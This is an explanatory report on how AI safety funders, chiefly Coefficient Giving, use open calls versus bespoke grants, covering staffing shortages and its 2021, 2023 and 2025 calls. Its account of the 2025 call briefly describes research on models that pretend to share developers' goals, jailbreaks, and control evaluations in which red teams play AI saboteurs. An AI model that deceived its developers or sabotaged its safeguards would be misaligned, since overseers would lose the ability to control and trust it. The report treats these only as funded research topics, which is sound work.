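# Open requests for proposals as a way to scale AI safety grantmaking

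## How calls and bespoke grants work, and why grantmaker time is scarce

AI safety is research and policy work meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, including catastrophe. Companies and governments pay for part of it, and philanthropic funders pay for much of the rest. Coefficient Giving, whose money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, is by far the largest of these philanthropic funders. It was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Coefficient Giving (2025) told its newsletter readers that the new name better fits a funder and adviser that works with many donors.

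Donors gave around $9 million to AI safety in 2017, according to *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a career guide from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit whose main funder is Coefficient Giving. In 2026, Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit more than $1 billion. Grantmakers are the employees who work out where that money should go by finding, investigating and recommending grants. They take the most care over the grant investigation, in which they check a proposal, the people behind it, their budget and the risks before recommending a decision.

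Proposals reach a grantmaker in two main ways. A request for proposals, or "call", is a published invitation to apply for funding, with stated topics, criteria and procedure. Many calls begin with an expression of interest (EOI), a short application that the funder uses to decide who may send a full proposal. A bespoke grant is one that the funder arranges individually with a grantee outside any call. Bespoke grants include renewals of earlier grants and grants for projects that the funder conceived.

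Bespoke grants are the norm in this field. Coefficient Giving identifies most of its grantees directly and runs calls only occasionally. Some smaller funders are even harder to approach. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated digest from a platform for small grants, the Astralis Foundation in the UK and Sweden takes no unsolicited requests, and the Swiss nonprofit Macroscopic Ventures does not answer most of the proposals it receives. A call may be the only way for a researcher unknown to grantmakers to be considered for funding.

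### One project, two routes

Two researchers at a Canadian university might want $300,000 to work out how inspectors from a neutral country could verify compliance with an international agreement on AI.

In autumn 2026, the researchers could have applied to *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call that Astralis Foundation ran with Macroscopic Ventures. It offered around $10 million for work on how countries other than the US and China can help make AI safe, with most grants between $100,000 and $2 million. By the time the researchers heard of it, staff had already written up what they wanted and what they would refuse, along with a reading list and answers to common questions. The first application should take under an hour for someone with a project in mind. Astralis expected to reply within four weeks and to reach a final decision within eight. Funders outside AI also use this two-step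 form. The Kauffman Foundation's *Letters of Interest process* for research grants starts with a short letter, and only applicants the foundation selects submit a full proposal.

A bespoke grant starts when a grantmaker reads a research team's paper, or meets the team at a conference, and asks what they would do with more money. Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes what usually happens next. The grantmaker writes a short note for a manager or another senior colleague, who decides whether to take the idea further. If it goes ahead, the investigation typically lasts one to three months and takes about 20 hours of the applicants' time. The grantmaker asks what the work would achieve, what could go wrong, and what the team would do with a larger or smaller sum. A longer write-up then goes to the people who approve grants, who tend to decide within a week or two.

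Once a grant is approved, Coefficient Giving recommends it to a legally separate entity or an outside partner, such as the Good Ventures Foundation, which carries out its own legal checks before payment. Over 99.5% of conditionally approved grants go through, but the checks take time. In 2024 the median wait from approval to payment was 22 days for individuals and for US nonprofits other than universities. For universities outside the US, like our Canadian one, it was 76 days. After payment, the grantmaker usually checks in about every six months, and if the grant is renewable, a new investigation begins as the old grant runs out.

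Open calls and bespoke grants differ mostly at the start. With either, once the funder has a promising proposal, someone still has to investigate it, approve it, pay the grant and follow up. Coefficient Giving sometimes lets open-call applicants go straight to the conditional approval stage, though, because their application already contains much of what an investigator would otherwise have to ask for. A call can save the funder the work of finding applicants and getting a first plan from them, but someone has to read every application.

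### Where staff time goes

Writing and publicizing a call takes the same amount of staff time whether it attracts five good projects or fifty, and the funder has to spend that time before the first application arrives. Much of it probably goes into thinking rather than drafting, because staff have to agree on what they want before they can ask for it. A bespoke grant needs no such document, but staff have to spend time searching for projects, including time on conferences, reading, and conversations that don't lead to a grant.

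Grantmakers have to screen every application, which can take a lot of time. 80,000 Hours reports that a single call may bring in 500 projects. If reading each one took 15 minutes, to use an illustrative figure, screening would take 125 hours before any investigation began. How much of that reading is useful depends on how many applications deserve a grant. When grantmaking.ai, a project housed under Manifund, gave away $1 million in the summer of 2026, it funded 33 projects out of 581 applications, or one for nearly every 18 applications. The average grant was about $30,000.

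Grantmakers spend time investigating every serious candidate, including those the funder ends up rejecting. Applicants have an incentive to make their plans sound good, so a grantmaker also talks to former colleagues and neutral experts. The grantmaker may also have to make awkward judgments, such as how much to hold a failed earlier project against an applicant. One grantmaker told 80,000 Hours that he looks for whichever fact would lead him to say no fastest. A good first-stage form serves the same purpose if it brings out that fact before the grantmaker has spent much time on the application.

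Finally, each award requires staff to settle the budget, complete legal checks, make the payment, hold check-ins and decide on renewal. Ending support can take another grant. In farm animal welfare, Coefficient Giving often gives groups it has decided not to renew one more year of funding to ease the transition. A commenter in an Effective Altruism Forum thread on the grantmaker shortage argued that legal risk and operating cost rise roughly in line with the number of grants, whatever their size, and that grants to individuals or to recipients abroad carry extra hidden costs. The commenter gave no figures, but the argument is plausible, and the payment times above are consistent with the part about foreign recipients.

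If that is right, small grants take more grantmaker time per dollar. Coefficient Giving usually takes one to three months to investigate a typical grant and four to six months for complex and multi-year commitments. Its AI grants range from $12,000 to $160 million, so investigation time grows far more slowly than grant size. A funder that measures its effort per dollar will therefore lean toward large grants to organizations it already knows.

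Bespoke grants also vary widely. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient Giving, divides the work of its AI teams into three parts: proposals that arrive through a call or otherwise, renewals, and new organizations that staff think up and then find a founder for. He writes that creating organizations takes "far more staff capacity per dollar moved" than either of the others. Any comparison of calls with bespoke grants therefore depends on whether the bespoke grant is a renewal or a new organization.

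### How scarce the time is

Julian Hazell, who had recently left Coefficient Giving's AI governance team, estimated in March 2026 that 30 to 60 full-time equivalents worldwide were investigating and recommending AI safety grants. He spent 20 minutes on the estimate and had little confidence in it. Including program leaders, advisers and people in neighboring roles raised it to perhaps 70 to 90.

A later count suggests that the narrower range is now on the low side. As of 1 November 2026, Manifund found 43 people on AI-focused teams among the 119 Coefficient Giving staff who work on grants. That puts one funder close to the middle of Hazell's range for the whole world. Manifund counted whole teams, though, so some of those 43 may rarely investigate a grant. Its figures for other funders, which include support staff, are about 18 people on AI safety at Longview Philanthropy, 12 at Astralis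 and 11 at Macroscopic. The profession is small even on this generous count, which comes to about 84 people across the four funders.

The money has grown much faster than the staff. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives its commitments for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and building organizations for the field):

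| Year | Committed |
|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million |
| 2025 | $351 million |
| 2026 (expected) | over $1 billion |

In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in the whole of 2025. Manifund's November bulletin still gives $1 billion as the expected total for the year. Other totals count different sets of grants. Manifund gets $409 million for 2025 by adding up the public grant lists of two Coefficient Giving funds, which leave out some large grants. Coefficient Giving (2025) counts only grants by its technical safety team, which ran a large call in 2025. It put these at $40 million for 2024 and expected more than $130 million for 2025. By contrast, Hazell compared old staff lists and found that Coefficient Giving's program staff had grown only about 2 to 2.5 times over the three years to the end of 2025.

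In its September 2026 update, Coefficient Giving named staff time as the main thing preventing it from having more impact. In a hiring post that spring, Coefficient Giving (2026) wrote that its biggest bottleneck was "people, not funding", with each grantmaker responsible on average for at least $10 million a year. Jake Mendel, of its technical team, writes in *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* that when the team neglects an area, it is probably because nobody has had time to think about it or has the expertise to tell good proposals from bad. Hazell recalled that some proposals that were plausibly good enough to fund waited too long or were rejected, mostly because nobody could evaluate them properly.

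These people are well informed, but most of them were recruiting when they wrote, and not everyone believes them. Marcus Abramovitch made a rough estimate of the workload in a comment under Muehlhauser's post. If about 1,400 people work full-time on AI safety and about 50 are grantmakers, there are 28 workers for each grantmaker, or roughly three organizations of ten people. Many of the 1,400 work for AI companies or governments and need no grant, and a good share of the remaining grants are renewals that should be quick to review. Abramovitch could not see why a grantmaker would struggle with that load.

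A Coefficient Giving grantmaker who posts as "cb" replied, in a personal capacity, that 1,400 was probably too low and that the ratio was the wrong one to use. Grantmakers spend much of their time bringing new people into the field, cb argued, so the relevant number is how many people could be working on AI safety if funded. cb added that renewals are not always quick, because grantmakers use them to advise on plans and hiring. Abramovitch accepted that recruiting people takes longer, but not the rest, and suggested that if there is more money than good places to put it, perhaps some grantmakers should leave and do the work themselves.

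"cb" seems right on the narrow point, since a count of people already in the field doesn't tell us how many hours it takes to find and check the next project, and neither side gave a figure for hours. But a different version of Abramovitch's doubt is still reasonable, because the shortage depends partly on funders' choices, including how carefully they investigate. A commenter called Buhl asked why Coefficient Giving did not lower its standard of rigor, and Hazell answered that, as far as he could tell, AI safety funders had been doing so over the past year. Coefficient Giving has since confirmed that it has shortened its own investigations and that a typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the investigator. The one-to-three-month figure may therefore be out of date.

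Hiring standards are another such choice. More than 1,500 people applied for the roles that Coefficient Giving advertised in spring 2026, according to a rejection email that an applicant posted in the same thread, yet Muehlhauser says it routinely hires fewer people than it planned to. It would rather leave a post empty than hire someone below its standard, partly because its managers are short of time too. Funders could also bring in part-time outside reviewers. Another commenter, David T, pointed out that grant programs elsewhere usually do this when grantmakers are short of time, though he conceded that independent AI specialists may be hard to find.

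Grantmaking also depends on the funding bar, the lowest expected value per dollar at which a funder will make a grant. The blogger Scott Alexander, who has worked as a temporary grant evaluator, said he could name five organizations able to absorb another $10 million. Muehlhauser answered that a good organization can have a funding gap because the extra spending would fall below the bar, or because nobody has had time to review its request. Lowering the bar would close the first kind of gap without new staff, while a better process might relieve the second, which comes from a shortage of grantmaker time.

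Whether a call is that better process depends partly on whether one measures staff time per grant or per dollar. Suppose a call produces forty grants of $300,000 and a single renewal moves the same $12 million. The call may well take less staff time per grant and far more per dollar. A call may also reduce fit, meaning how closely the funded work matches what the funder most wants done. Our two Canadians would write their application to suit Astralis's published list of topics, whereas a grantmaker talking with them over two months could steer them toward a different question. A call may also reduce flexibility, the freedom of both sides to change the topic, plan, amount or timing once the process has begun. Neither loss is inevitable, since by Muehlhauser's account investigators often reshape the proposals that calls bring in. We should therefore use the cases to check whether calls save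 evaluator effort, per grant and per dollar, and how much they reduce fit and flexibility.

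## Open Philanthropy's earlier calls, for deep learning alignment and for agent benchmarks

In 2021 and 2023, Open Philanthropy invited anyone to apply for funding for technical AI safety research. The 2021 call covered four broad research areas, while the 2023 call was only for tests of what AI agents can do. In 2024, about half of its spending on technical safety research went to those tests, or more by some counts.

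### The 2021 call for deep learning projects

Alignment is the problem of building AI systems that reliably try to do what their designers intended, even when the systems are more capable than the designers. In August 2021, Open Philanthropy posted an incomplete draft of a call for alignment projects on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers in the field, and asked for comments. Staff had more or less settled on the topics by then. The final version invited projects that used deep learning, the training of large neural networks, in four areas:

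- measuring and forecasting risks, such as a model learning to exploit flaws in its reward signal
- improving human feedback, so that people can train models on tasks that are too hard or too expensive to judge in the ordinary way
- interpretability, which means working out how a neural network produces its answers
- truthful and honest AI, meaning models that avoid false statements and accurately report what they believe

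Applicants could request up to $1 million over up to two years, and had to apply by January 10, 2022. Open Philanthropy planned to narrow the pool by late February, ask the remaining applicants further questions, and decide by late March. It would not renew grants, but might invite outstanding grantees to apply for larger, longer ones. Grantees had to send a three-page report every six months.

The awards date from April 2022, so the timetable roughly held. An early version of Open Philanthropy's grant page, *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems*, gives a total of $14.5 million. The current version, from Good Ventures, gives $16.6 million and names 24 researchers. Eight worked on truthfulness, seven on human feedback, six on interpretability, two on measuring risks and one outside the four areas. All but one were at universities or similar academic institutes.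 The early version also named four people with no institution. Without the number of applications, we can't tell whether independent researchers rarely applied or rarely succeeded.

Most of the people who designed the call didn't run it. Ajeya Cotra, who later led the funder's technical safety grantmaking, gives the staffing history in *New roles on my team* (2023). Nick Beckstead started the call while running a team of three plus Asya Bergal, who worked half-time. All three full members left for other jobs in 2021. Bergal then handled the smaller grants, including this call and a PhD fellowship, while Holden Karnofsky handled the larger ones.

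Cotra estimated that Open Philanthropy recommended about $25 million in technical safety grants in 2022, considerably more than in any of the previous several years, and with fewer staff. If her figure includes the deep learning call, that call accounted for more than half of the total. Its written criteria and fixed timetable probably made it easier to hand over to other staff than half-finished conversations with researchers. But nobody seems to have recorded how many hours staff spent on it, and a program can also make grants quickly by reviewing applications less closely.

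### The 2023 call for agent benchmarks

Cotra began making grants in late 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed and left hundreds of people unsure whether its foundation would pay the grants it had promised them. Open Philanthropy put out an emergency call, and Cotra told 80,000 Hours that she made about 50 grants in roughly six weeks, with no chance to examine any of them in depth. She also thought Open Philanthropy had based its earlier technical grants mostly on whether the applicant was a good researcher who cared about AI safety. She wanted to be able to explain why a line of research addressed a critical problem, and to defend that view against informed critics.

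The result was a call for benchmarks for agents. Benchmarks are standard sets of tasks for comparing AI systems, and agents are language models connected to software that carries out the actions they choose, such as running a program or using a browser, and feeds back the results. Experts disagreed widely about how soon agents might do most professional work or cause large-scale harm. Most existing benchmarks did little to resolve this disagreement because they tested chatbots on self-contained questions.

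In July and August 2023, Cotra wrote a four-page description of the work she hoped to fund. She then asked 47 senior people in the field whether paying for better measurement would do more harm than good, since it might also speed up AI development. In Cotra's *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs* (2023), 25 of the 30 who replied were positive or leaned positive, and one leaned negative. Cotra had told them to ignore opportunity cost, so their answers didn't account for what else she could have done with her time. One firm supporter, Daniel Kokotajlo, raised this anyway and put the chance that she had something better to do at about 50%.

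Cotra (2023) announced the call for agent benchmarks on November 10 in *Two New Requests for Proposals*, along with a broader call. The benchmark call had no deadline, and staff judged applications as they came in. Open Philanthropy expected to pay between $300,000 and $3 million per project over six months to two years, including computing costs. Each project had to produce a set of tasks and the scores of at least one existing agent on them.

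The call was unusually specific about what made a good benchmark. A high score should reflect real ability, so the call favored tasks from actual professions over games. The hardest tasks should be important ones that would take a human expert at least a few hours. Scores should rise gradually as agents improve, for instance through partial credit. To get these properties, the funder would accept benchmarks that were expensive to run, needed human graders or contained only ten or twenty tasks. It would not consider projects to build better agents, test whether models refuse harmful requests, or measure models' values.

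Open Philanthropy's companion call, *Studying and Forecasting the Real-World Impacts of Systems Built from LLMs*, accepted almost any other evidence about the effects of language models, including randomized trials, surveys and expert forecasts. Staff warned that they would probably reject more of these proposals and might take longer to investigate the ones they funded, because the quality would vary more. This suggests that narrow calls save effort per application, but it was a forecast, and Open Philanthropy did not later report how many hours staff spent. The companion call closed in May 2024 after $2 million in grants, and the benchmark call closed that July after $25 million. Surveys may cost less than benchmarks, so the difference in funding is weak evidence of any difference in quality between the two sets of applicants.

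### What the benchmark money bought

The grants varied a lot in size. Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University LLM Cyberoffense Benchmark* records $2.9 million for a team under Percy Liang to test agents' hacking skills. Its *Straumli LLM Cyberoffense Benchmark* records $400,000 for a project outside a university on the same subject. Liang had commented on a draft of the call. Daniel Kang, a University of Illinois professor whom the 2021 call had also funded, received $265,000 for hacking benchmarks in April 2025, according to Good Ventures' *Daniel Kang — LLM Hacking Benchmarks*. The funder credited this grant to the benchmark call, which had closed nine months earlier. So the timing was somewhat flexible, and at least some of the money went to people the funder already knew.

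Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, reports that the US and UK governments, OpenAI and Anthropic were already using some of the benchmarks to help measure whether AI could assist with cyberattacks or the creation of pandemics. Coefficient Giving's *Capability evaluations are not on track*, a follow-up call from early 2025, names two of them, LAB-Bench, which covers biology research skills, and Cybench, which covers cybersecurity. Government testers in both countries used these two to examine Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

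Open Philanthropy had wanted benchmarks hard enough to give warning of extreme capabilities, and the benchmark call only partly achieved this. An updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already matched or beaten human performance in two of the five LAB-Bench categories that the follow-up call cites. Cybench did not directly test whether an agent could discover the most valuable software flaws, those that nobody else yet knows about. Within about seven months of closing the benchmark call, Open Philanthropy was asking for harder benchmarks.

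A July 2024 forum post, *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants*, questioned the fit for a different reason, pointing out that at least two grants, to Princeton and Carnegie Mellon, went to professors who also develop agents. The Princeton project, at just over $1 million, was a benchmark for software engineering. The call excluded projects whose main aim was a better agent, but it couldn't stop grantees from using a good benchmark to build one. Staff had considered this risk in their webinar slides, *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs*, which suggest keeping some benchmarks private and give the presenter's view that for most benchmarks the gains in understanding and governance outweigh the harm from speeding up agent development. These grantees were doing what the call had asked for, so the disagreement was about the funder's priorities.

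### How one call concentrated the portfolio

In October 2024, Thomas Barnes sorted the technical safety grants on Open Philanthropy's public list by research area, judging mostly by their names. The grants listed for 2024 so far totaled $28 million, of which about $19 million (68%) had gone to evaluations and benchmarks and about $9 million to everything else. He projected the totals to the end of the year and estimated that funding outside evaluations had fallen by about 80% since 2022.

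A grant's name is weak evidence of what it funded. The awards from the 2021 call appear under a single heading that mentions only "deep learning systems", though they funded work ranging from interpretability to forecasting risks. It is also unclear what counts as technical safety research. Barnes counted about $62 million for 2022, two and a half times Cotra's estimate for the same year. The deep learning awards date from April 2022, which falls in Barnes's baseline year, so part of the decline he measured may just reflect the end of that call.

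Max Nadeau, who worked at Open Philanthropy and had helped write the benchmark call, replied that the public list was incomplete. He appears to have been right, because Berger later put the full-year total at roughly $50 million, and grants made after October are unlikely to explain the whole difference from the list. The $25 million for benchmarks is about half of that total. Coefficient Giving later gave a figure of $40 million for its technical safety team in 2024, which would put the share a little above 60% if it covers the same grants. Barnes's 68% was too high for the full year, but he was right that one topic dominated.

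His figure of an 80% fall is less well supported. If benchmarks received $25 million of the $50 million spent in 2024, the other $25 million is about equal to Cotra's estimate of the funder's spending on all technical safety research in 2022. On the funder's own figures, then, spending doubled in two years and benchmarks received roughly the whole increase. The two totals may cover different kinds of grants, so we can't conclude that funding for every other topic held steady, but they make a collapse in other funding look doubtful.

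Nadeau also defended the choice of topic, arguing that evaluations can motivate safeguards because evidence that a model is dangerous gives companies and governments a reason to act. Nate Soares had questioned that link in Cotra's survey a year earlier. He thought that evaluations might create a false sense of security, and that nobody had a workable plan for what to do once a test showed dangerous capabilities. The government tests partly support Nadeau, since the benchmarks did reach people with some power to respond. But the tests don't show whether any developer added a safeguard because of a benchmark score.

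A call can concentrate a portfolio in this way even if nobody intends to neglect other topics. Once staff have worked out what makes a good benchmark, they can judge another benchmark proposal more easily than one on an unfamiliar topic. Applicants also respond to what the funder advertises. But the effect depends on how narrow the call is. The 2021 call may have supplied an even larger share of its year's grants, but it spread the money over four areas.

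### Too few staff, or a change of priorities

A shortage of grantmakers is the simplest explanation for the lopsided portfolio. In October 2023, just before the benchmark call opened, Cotra said her team was probably more constrained than any other at Open Philanthropy working on catastrophic risks. She thought its giving could easily double or more with more capacity. Peter Favaloro, who took over the technical safety portfolio in late 2024, agreed in a forum comment that a lack of grantmakers had held back the work too much. But he added that when the team looked for opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to fund.

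Cotra's own account points more toward choice. She told 80,000 Hours that renewals and requests from people the funder knew went through fairly quickly, based on the researcher's record and motives, and that she put the effort this saved into a bet on benchmarks and other evidence about AI's effects. She acknowledged that a skeptic could say she could have put in far less effort and funded "twice as much volume in grants across 10 different areas". If that is even roughly right, the same small team could have run a much broader program in 2024.

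Adding staff would not necessarily have fixed the problem right away, either. Several people worked part-time on the benchmark call, and Cotra thought she might have got through the grants faster alone. She found it hard to delegate, partly because the approach was still vague and depended so much on her own judgment. An open call can therefore take a lot of an expert's time even when its public criteria are detailed.

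Berger gives both explanations. He wrote that Open Philanthropy had expanded technical safety funding too slowly, and blamed both difficulty hiring senior people and disappointment with the results of past grants. The second reason is a judgment about priorities, which he came to regret because he thought the funder had been slow to notice that progress in AI was making technical research more valuable.

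I think the funder put benchmarks first mainly by choice, and that it had so little time left for other topics mainly because of a shortage of staff. I can't be more precise, because the published evidence doesn't show how many hours staff spent on each topic in 2024, or how many good proposals on other topics waited or failed for lack of a reviewer. The steep growth in technical safety grants in 2025 doesn't settle the question, because by then the funder had both a larger team and a higher opinion of the research.

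## Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for technical AI safety research

Open Philanthropy had put about half of one year's technical safety money into a single topic through its agent-benchmark call. Early in 2025 it opened a much broader call, with 21 research areas and about $40 million to spend over five months. That was nearly as much as it had given to technical safety work in all of 2024, and it was ready to spend substantially more if the applications were good enough.

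In the forum comment where he conceded that a lack of grantmakers had held the work back, Favaloro also wrote that he had spent several months setting up a new technical team. He had already hired some junior grantmakers, expected to publish an open call within a few months, and planned to look for more grantmakers after that.

### Twenty-one areas, with stars and daggers

Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) sorts the research areas into five groups. Staff starred the eight areas they were most eager to fund and put a dagger next to three where they would set a high bar.

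| Group | Areas | Starred | Daggered | Example of the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial machine learning | 5 | 4 | 0 | Attacking an AI system to find where its safeguards fail |
| Sophisticated misbehavior | 5 | 2 | 0 | Studying when a model pretends to share its developers' goals |
| Model transparency | 7 | 1 | 1 | Using a network's internal activity to predict or change what it does |
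| Trust from first principles | 2 | 1 | 0 | Estimating the chance of bad behavior too rare to show up in tests |
| Alternative approaches | 2 | 0 | 2 | Proposing an entirely new plan for aligning superintelligence |

Staff asked applicants with several ideas to avoid areas marked with a dagger and, ideally, to choose a starred one. Staff expected to fund some projects outside the listed areas, but gave those lower priority.

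The stars and daggers help applicants screen their own ideas before applying. A researcher with one idea for a more transparent kind of language model and another for testing an AI monitoring system would submit the second, so staff would get a proposal closer to what they wanted and never have to read the first. The marks don't help someone whose only good idea falls in a daggered area, who has to apply despite poor odds or look for funding elsewhere.

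A companion guide, Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), sets out what staff wanted in each area ("TAIS" stands for technical AI safety). For example, many academics study jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do something its developers tried to prevent. Most of that research tests whether an attacker can make a model answer when it should refuse. Staff wanted evidence of a more worrying failure, in which a model competently pursues a forbidden goal over several steps or across changes in the situation. They excluded mere mistakes and hallucinations because they expected those to fade as models improved. They also preferred inputs that might set off the behavior by accident over inputs that ask for something harmful.

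The call was just as specific about control evaluations, which test whether a set of safeguards would stop AI systems that were secretly trying to sabotage their developers. A proposal needed a set of useful tasks that also gave a malicious model the chance to do harm, a "blue team" to design the safeguards, and a "red team" to play the saboteur. A grantmaker can check a short application against these requirements in minutes, and applicants can save even more time by checking their ideas before writing one.

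Detailed criteria also carry a risk for the funder. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger, writing about ambitious funders in general, warned against thinking that a funder has all the answers and can treat grantees "almost like subcontractors". The technical call gave applicants more freedom than a subcontract would, since many of its criteria were only "nice to have" and its example projects were suggestions. Still, it gave far more direction than the 2021 call.

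### From 300 words to a decision

Applicants first submitted a 300-word expression of interest (EOI). Staff read EOIs as they arrived and aimed to reply within two weeks. If 500 people had applied, their EOIs would have totaled 150,000 words, which one person could have read in roughly ten hours. Deciding takes longer than reading, but the word limit reduces the time that both applicants and staff spend on weak applications.

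But 300 words leave little room to explain an unfamiliar idea. A reviewer who doesn't know the area well enough to fill in the gaps may have to rely on the applicant's reputation or turn the idea down, so a very short form probably favors conventional projects and known researchers.

Some applicants received a third answer, "revise and resubmit", which academic journals also use. It lets staff keep considering a promising researcher whose project is poorly aimed, and it should improve the project's fit with the call. But someone has to work out what is wrong with the first version and then read the second. Resubmissions also lengthened the first stage. EOIs closed on April 15, 2025, but Open Philanthropy left the form open for resubmissions until July 15. During those three months it also accepted late EOIs from new applicants, with a high bar and slower replies, because most of the staff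 had moved on to later stages.

Applicants who passed this stage then sent in their research plans, organizational structure, timeline and budget. For a small grant, staff expected to need only this and a short video call. For a larger one, staff wanted to discuss their biggest concerns with the applicant. Most grants would be between $50,000 and $5 million, and could pay for anything from access to commercial AI models to a new research institute. Staff hoped to speed up some of the grants that covered only research expenses, and warned that new institutes would face more checks and a higher standard.

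Funders can match the depth of an investigation to the size of a grant without running a call, and Open Philanthropy already did so for its other grants. The call made this easier because applicants chose a type of grant on the first form, so staff could send each group the right questions. But applicants who picked the wrong category could get a proposal form with no place for salaries or travel, and had to write in for another.

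The funder also capped indirect costs, the overheads that universities add to a grant, at 10% of direct costs. Publishing a cap saves both sides from negotiating. But some universities waive overheads on gifts, so applicants there could ask to receive the money as a gift. Logistics staff then had to agree on the arrangements with the university for each of these grants.

Open Philanthropy changed the timetable while the process was under way. *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), an earlier version of the same page, offered a decision within roughly two months of the application. The later version counts the two months from when the full proposal arrives. The first reply could take two weeks, and staff recommended submitting the proposal within six weeks of an invitation. An applicant who used all that time could wait about four months, which is no faster than a typical bespoke grant.

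Staff also removed a July 15 deadline for full proposals, hoping to spread out the submissions. They kept considering proposals into August and September, but warned that their bar would rise as they turned to other projects. This gave applicants more freedom over timing but made the standard somewhat less consistent, since a proposal good enough in June might fail in September. The change also shows that reviewing full proposals strained the team. A 300-word form can make the first stage quick, but each invitation leads to a longer proposal that a technical grantmaker has to read closely, and a shared deadline brings those proposals in all at once.

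### What the call cost to write, and what else it did

The guide contains 21 descriptions, links to hundreds of papers and posts, and suggests about a hundred projects. *Coefficient Giving*, which describes a placement with the technical team offered by the AI safety training program MATS, gives some idea of the work involved in writing such a guide. Fellows may draft a section of a future call under a mentor's guidance, a task that usually involves "time-intensive literature reviews" and collecting the views of many outside people. Nobody has published how many hours the 2025 version took.

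This work doesn't increase with the size of the call, so it matters less for larger calls, and reusing the text would spread it further. Coefficient Giving wrote in a job advert for its technical team that, with more staff, it might update and reopen the call periodically, or even keep it open permanently. But the research moves quickly, so a list of open problems soon needs revising. Junior staff or fellows can do some of the reading if a senior person has time to guide them, but Cotra had found such delegation hard during the benchmark call.

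The reading and interviews also prepare the team to judge proposals. Someone who has just reviewed the work on hidden reasoning in language models, for example, can evaluate a proposal on that topic faster. Shorter investigations should therefore offset some of the time spent writing the call, and a fair comparison with bespoke grants would have to count both the time spent and the time saved.

Jake Mendel, who joined the team in late 2024, considers finding proposals more important than sorting them. His *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* (2025) says that he spends most of his time trying to get better proposals by writing calls, pitching research ideas to promising people and steering applicants toward more ambitious or better-aimed projects. Only the calls reach people he has never met. The other two methods take up his time in individual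 conversations, which continue after a call opens because applicants need steering too.

If he is right, a call helps create projects as well as collect existing ones. Before the call, Favaloro's team had looked for excellent projects ready to fund and found surprisingly few. In 2025 it made more than 200 grants. The team's standards may have changed in between, and AI had certainly advanced, but the contrast fits the idea that many good projects take shape only when a funder describes what it wants and offers to pay.

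The call was also meant to bring in researchers from outside the field. Open Philanthropy encouraged applications from people who had "barely thought about" the listed topics, and suggested that they start by reading its reasons for worrying about advanced AI. It offered to help new professors set up their labs, including those still looking for a position. Max Nadeau, another of the technical grantmakers, commented under Mendel's post that Mendel had funded dozens of projects by capable researchers, many of whom would not otherwise have worked on AI safety. Nadeau was describing all of Mendel's grants, so some of these researchers may not have come through this call. The call's text was also useful to people without a grant, since another commenter used it to help people moving into the field think about which experiments they would like to run.

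Open Philanthropy described the call as partly an experiment to measure demand for funding. It told people to apply even if they weren't sure they would accept a grant, and let them submit as many EOIs as they liked. This works against the aim of saving evaluators' effort, because staff have to read applications that may come to nothing. It also makes the number of EOIs a poor measure of demand, since one person may submit several without strongly wanting to pursue any of them. The number of good full proposals would be a better measure.

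### What happened in 2025

Open Philanthropy, by then renamed Coefficient Giving, reported in March 2026 that its technical safety giving had risen from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants. It has elsewhere reported the 2024 total as $40 million and as roughly $50 million, but giving more than tripled by any of these figures. Berger wrote that the call had "helped" bring about the increase.

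Coefficient Giving does not appear to have published how many EOIs it received, how many applicants it invited to submit full proposals, what share of those it funded, or how much it spent through the call. The job advert mentions "substantial interest" from researchers throughout the year, which is almost the only public information about the demand the call found. A few individual awards are public. A university notice from September 2025, copied by the funding database Granted AI, reports that Huan Sun, a computer science professor, won two grants through the call, so the number of people funded may be smaller than the number of grants.

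Berger also wrote that the funder changed its approval process for this call so that the team could move faster, and that other teams were considering something similar. He did not describe the change. It may have been the shortcut that lets some open-call applicants go straight to the conditional approval stage, or an early version of the funder's current rule of one sign-off besides the investigator's. In its September 2026 update, Coefficient Giving credited two staff members with a spring 2026 project to speed up its grantmaking, so the technical call may have been a trial for a wider reform.

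Faster approval does not depend on an open call, and the funder has since shortened approvals for bespoke grants too. A call may be a good place to try a faster process, because it produces many similar and fairly small grants, and senior staff can agree on the rules for all of them at once. But if the sign-off rule explains much of the team's speed in 2025, comparing the call with the slower bespoke grants of earlier years would overstate how much time the open call itself saved.

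### How much of the growth the call can explain

Technical safety giving rose by $111 million. If the call spent the $40 million that Open Philanthropy had planned, and Open Philanthropy would not otherwise have funded any of those projects, the call accounts for about 36% of the increase and a quarter of the year's total. The call would have had to spend almost three times its planned budget to account for the whole increase. This is possible, because Open Philanthropy had said it could go well above $40 million, but nobody has reported that it happened.

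The rest of the money went through other routes. The technical team also supports established research groups such as FAR.AI and Redwood Research and helps start new organizations. Early in 2025, Open Philanthropy ran a separate call for harder capability tests. Because grants to established organizations tend to be larger than grants for a single project, the technical safety research call probably accounts for a bigger share of the 200 grants than of the $157 million.

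The $40 million estimate could be too high or too low. Some applicants already knew the grantmakers and might have received the same money without the call by emailing them. But the team might also have met researchers through the call and later given them bespoke grants, which wouldn't appear in the call's total. A few of the late proposals may also have led to grants in 2026.

Staffing is the other obvious explanation. Mendel wrote in late 2025 that the team's headcount had tripled in a year and that its grants had roughly tripled as well. If both figures are about right, the team gave about as much per person in 2025 as in 2024. The more exact totals in Berger's letter show giving growing by a factor of 3.4, which would mean an increase of about 14% per person. That difference is too small to mean much because the headcount figure is approximate.

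The call does not appear to have let each grantmaker move much more money, but there are reasons to think it helped more than this suggests. Output per person held steady while the team tripled in size, even though new grantmakers usually need time to learn the job. The team also had to write the call that year as well as run it. And if the call shifted funding toward smaller projects by people new to the funder, the team did more work for each dollar it granted.

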